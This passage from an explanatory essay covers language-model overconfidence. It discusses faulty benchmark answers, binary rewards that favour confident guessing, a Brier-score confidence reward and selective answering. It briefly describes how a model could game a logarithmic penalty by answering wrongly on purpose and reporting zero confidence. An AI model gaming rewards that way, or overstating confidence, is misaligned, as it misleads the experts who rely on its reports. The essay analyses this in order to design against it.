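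The filter is also more likely to let a question through if its official answer is wrong, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all 2,500 questions. The experts accepted 668 as they were, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some corrections affected only the explanation, so the table's last two rows cover only text questions where the experts changed the problem or the answer.

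| Questions | Model | Accuracy, original → corrected | Calibration error, original → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text set | GPT-5.2 | 33% → 43% | 45 → 36 |
| Full text set | Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% → 47% | 40 → 32 |
| Corrected problem or answer | GPT-5.2 | 14% → 52% | 63 → 28 |
| Corrected problem or answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% → 50% | 59 → 27 |

About a fifth of these models' measured calibration error on the full set came from faulty questions and answers. The true share could be larger, because the set still includes the unsettled questions, or smaller, because the experts used models' answers as one source of evidence for their corrections. Either way, a lot of overconfidence remained.

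Zhai and colleagues also found that models were 2 to 11 points more confident after the experts repaired a faulty problem statement. Low confidence can therefore be a sign that the question is faulty, which is another reason for an expert to read low-confidence outputs first.

### Rewards for being right and rewards for honest confidence

The human findings are least useful for working out how to reduce a model's overconfidence. Models probably have no self-esteem to protect. Training rewards also work differently from the cash prizes and champagne that failed to improve people's calibration, because they change the model over thousands of attempts.

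Developers often train reasoning models by giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore earns as much as a careful solution, and an admission of uncertainty earns nothing. Many benchmarks have the same problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that SWE-bench, an influential programming test, gives a wrong solution the same score as a response that expresses uncertainty. Michael and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may also reward a confident tone.

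*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) followed a small model, Qwen3-8B, through training with right-or-wrong rewards. Its average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 88% to over 98%, and the standard deviation of its confidence fell from about 8 points to 3. The higher average would not harm experts who review a fixed number of answers, but the smaller spread could make it harder to choose which answers to review if it means that more of them get the same rating.

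Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a reward for accurate confidence. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model reports 60%, its average reward is 0.36. If it reports 100%, its average reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. In general, if an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the model gets the highest average reward, p², by reporting *p*. Since p² increases with *p*, the model also gets a higher average reward by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

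As in Park and colleagues' training, the point for right answers keeps the model from answering wrongly on purpose and reporting 0% confidence. With some other penalties, the model could still score higher by doing this. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, an honest model with a 50% chance of being right would score about −0.19 on average, but it could score zero by making a deliberate mistake and reporting 0% confidence.

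Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage. They had removed some of the necessary passages, so the model couldn't always know the answer. They then tested the model on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other sets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
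|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 40% | 0.54 | 53 points | 53% | 0.54 | 40 points |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63% | 0.50 | 37 | 54% | 0.50 | 46 |
| With the confidence reward | 62% | 0.69 | 3 | 56% | 0.68 | 21 |

The right-or-wrong reward improved accuracy on HotpotQA by 23 points, but the model's confidence became useless for choosing which answers to check. Its ECE fell on HotpotQA only because its accuracy rose somewhat closer to its confidence, and its ECE rose on the other datasets. The confidence reward fixed most of this while lowering accuracy by about one point. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, however, reports that existing methods of this kind do reduce accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach to the model's confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

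Asking the model to think more helped much less than changing the reward. When Damani and colleagues had the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward analyse its uncertainty before giving a rating, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. Similarly, the German students who were warned about overconfidence hadn't improved.

### Asking the same model again

Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times without it remembering its earlier answers. Averaging its confidence ratings reduces random error but leaves any stable bias. Damani and colleagues had their model reassess the same answer several times and found that averaging improved the Brier score only modestly, because the ratings were already similar. Random error therefore seems to explain little of the remaining miscalibration, at least in this model. In the human studies, by contrast, Juslin and colleagues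 attributed a substantial part of the hard-easy effect to random error.

Asking a model the same question several times can also reveal overconfidence without an answer key. Suppose it sometimes gives one answer with 80% confidence and sometimes a different one with 70%. Only one can be right, yet the two ratings add up to 150%. For the model trained with the confidence reward, these totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but above it on unfamiliar sets. Experts could treat totals above 100% as a warning that a cut-off no longer works. This method won't help if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, so it can't replace the random checks.

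### Answering only when confident

A developer can also have the model answer only when its confidence is high enough. This saves expert time if the confidence is still informative on tasks unlike those in training. In Damani and colleagues' main experiment, the model's confidence ranked answers almost as well on new tasks as on familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.69, but the ECE was seven times as large. Having the model answer only the half of the questions it was most confident about would therefore have kept working about as well as before, but a fixed threshold of 80% confidence would not.

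The ranking doesn't always carry over this well. When they trained the model on mathematics instead, its AUROC fell from 0.67 on mathematics to 0.60 on other subjects. They also trained separate models to judge whether the answers were right. These had an AUROC of 0.78 on mathematics but only 0.55 to 0.57 elsewhere, which is little better than guessing. A checker that works well on familiar tasks may therefore be almost useless on new ones. These experiments don't isolate the effect of difficulty, because the new tasks weren't always harder. They included simple arithmetic word problems as well as graduate-level science.

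Even if a confidence ranking carries over, using it to select answers removes only some of the errors. With 56% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.68, keeping the most confident half of the answers would raise accuracy to about 69% if confidence follows bell curves, so nearly a third of the kept answers would still be wrong. The gain may be smaller on questions that only some models can answer, because Moran and Whiting found that confidence was a weak guide to performance on those.

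The geometric analysis study is the closest test of selective answering at the limit of a current model's ability. If ChatGPT had attempted only the nine problems it gave itself at least an 80% chance of solving, it would have solved three. According to Khaitan and colleagues, when it estimated its chances, it often mistook a plausible way of simplifying a problem for a full proof. But by the end of the three weeks, after separate copies of the model had checked the work, it did not claim to have solved any of the 78 problems it had failed to solve. Its judgment after working on a problem and checking the result was far more reliable than its forecast, so experts should ask for a new confidence rating after the work has been checked.
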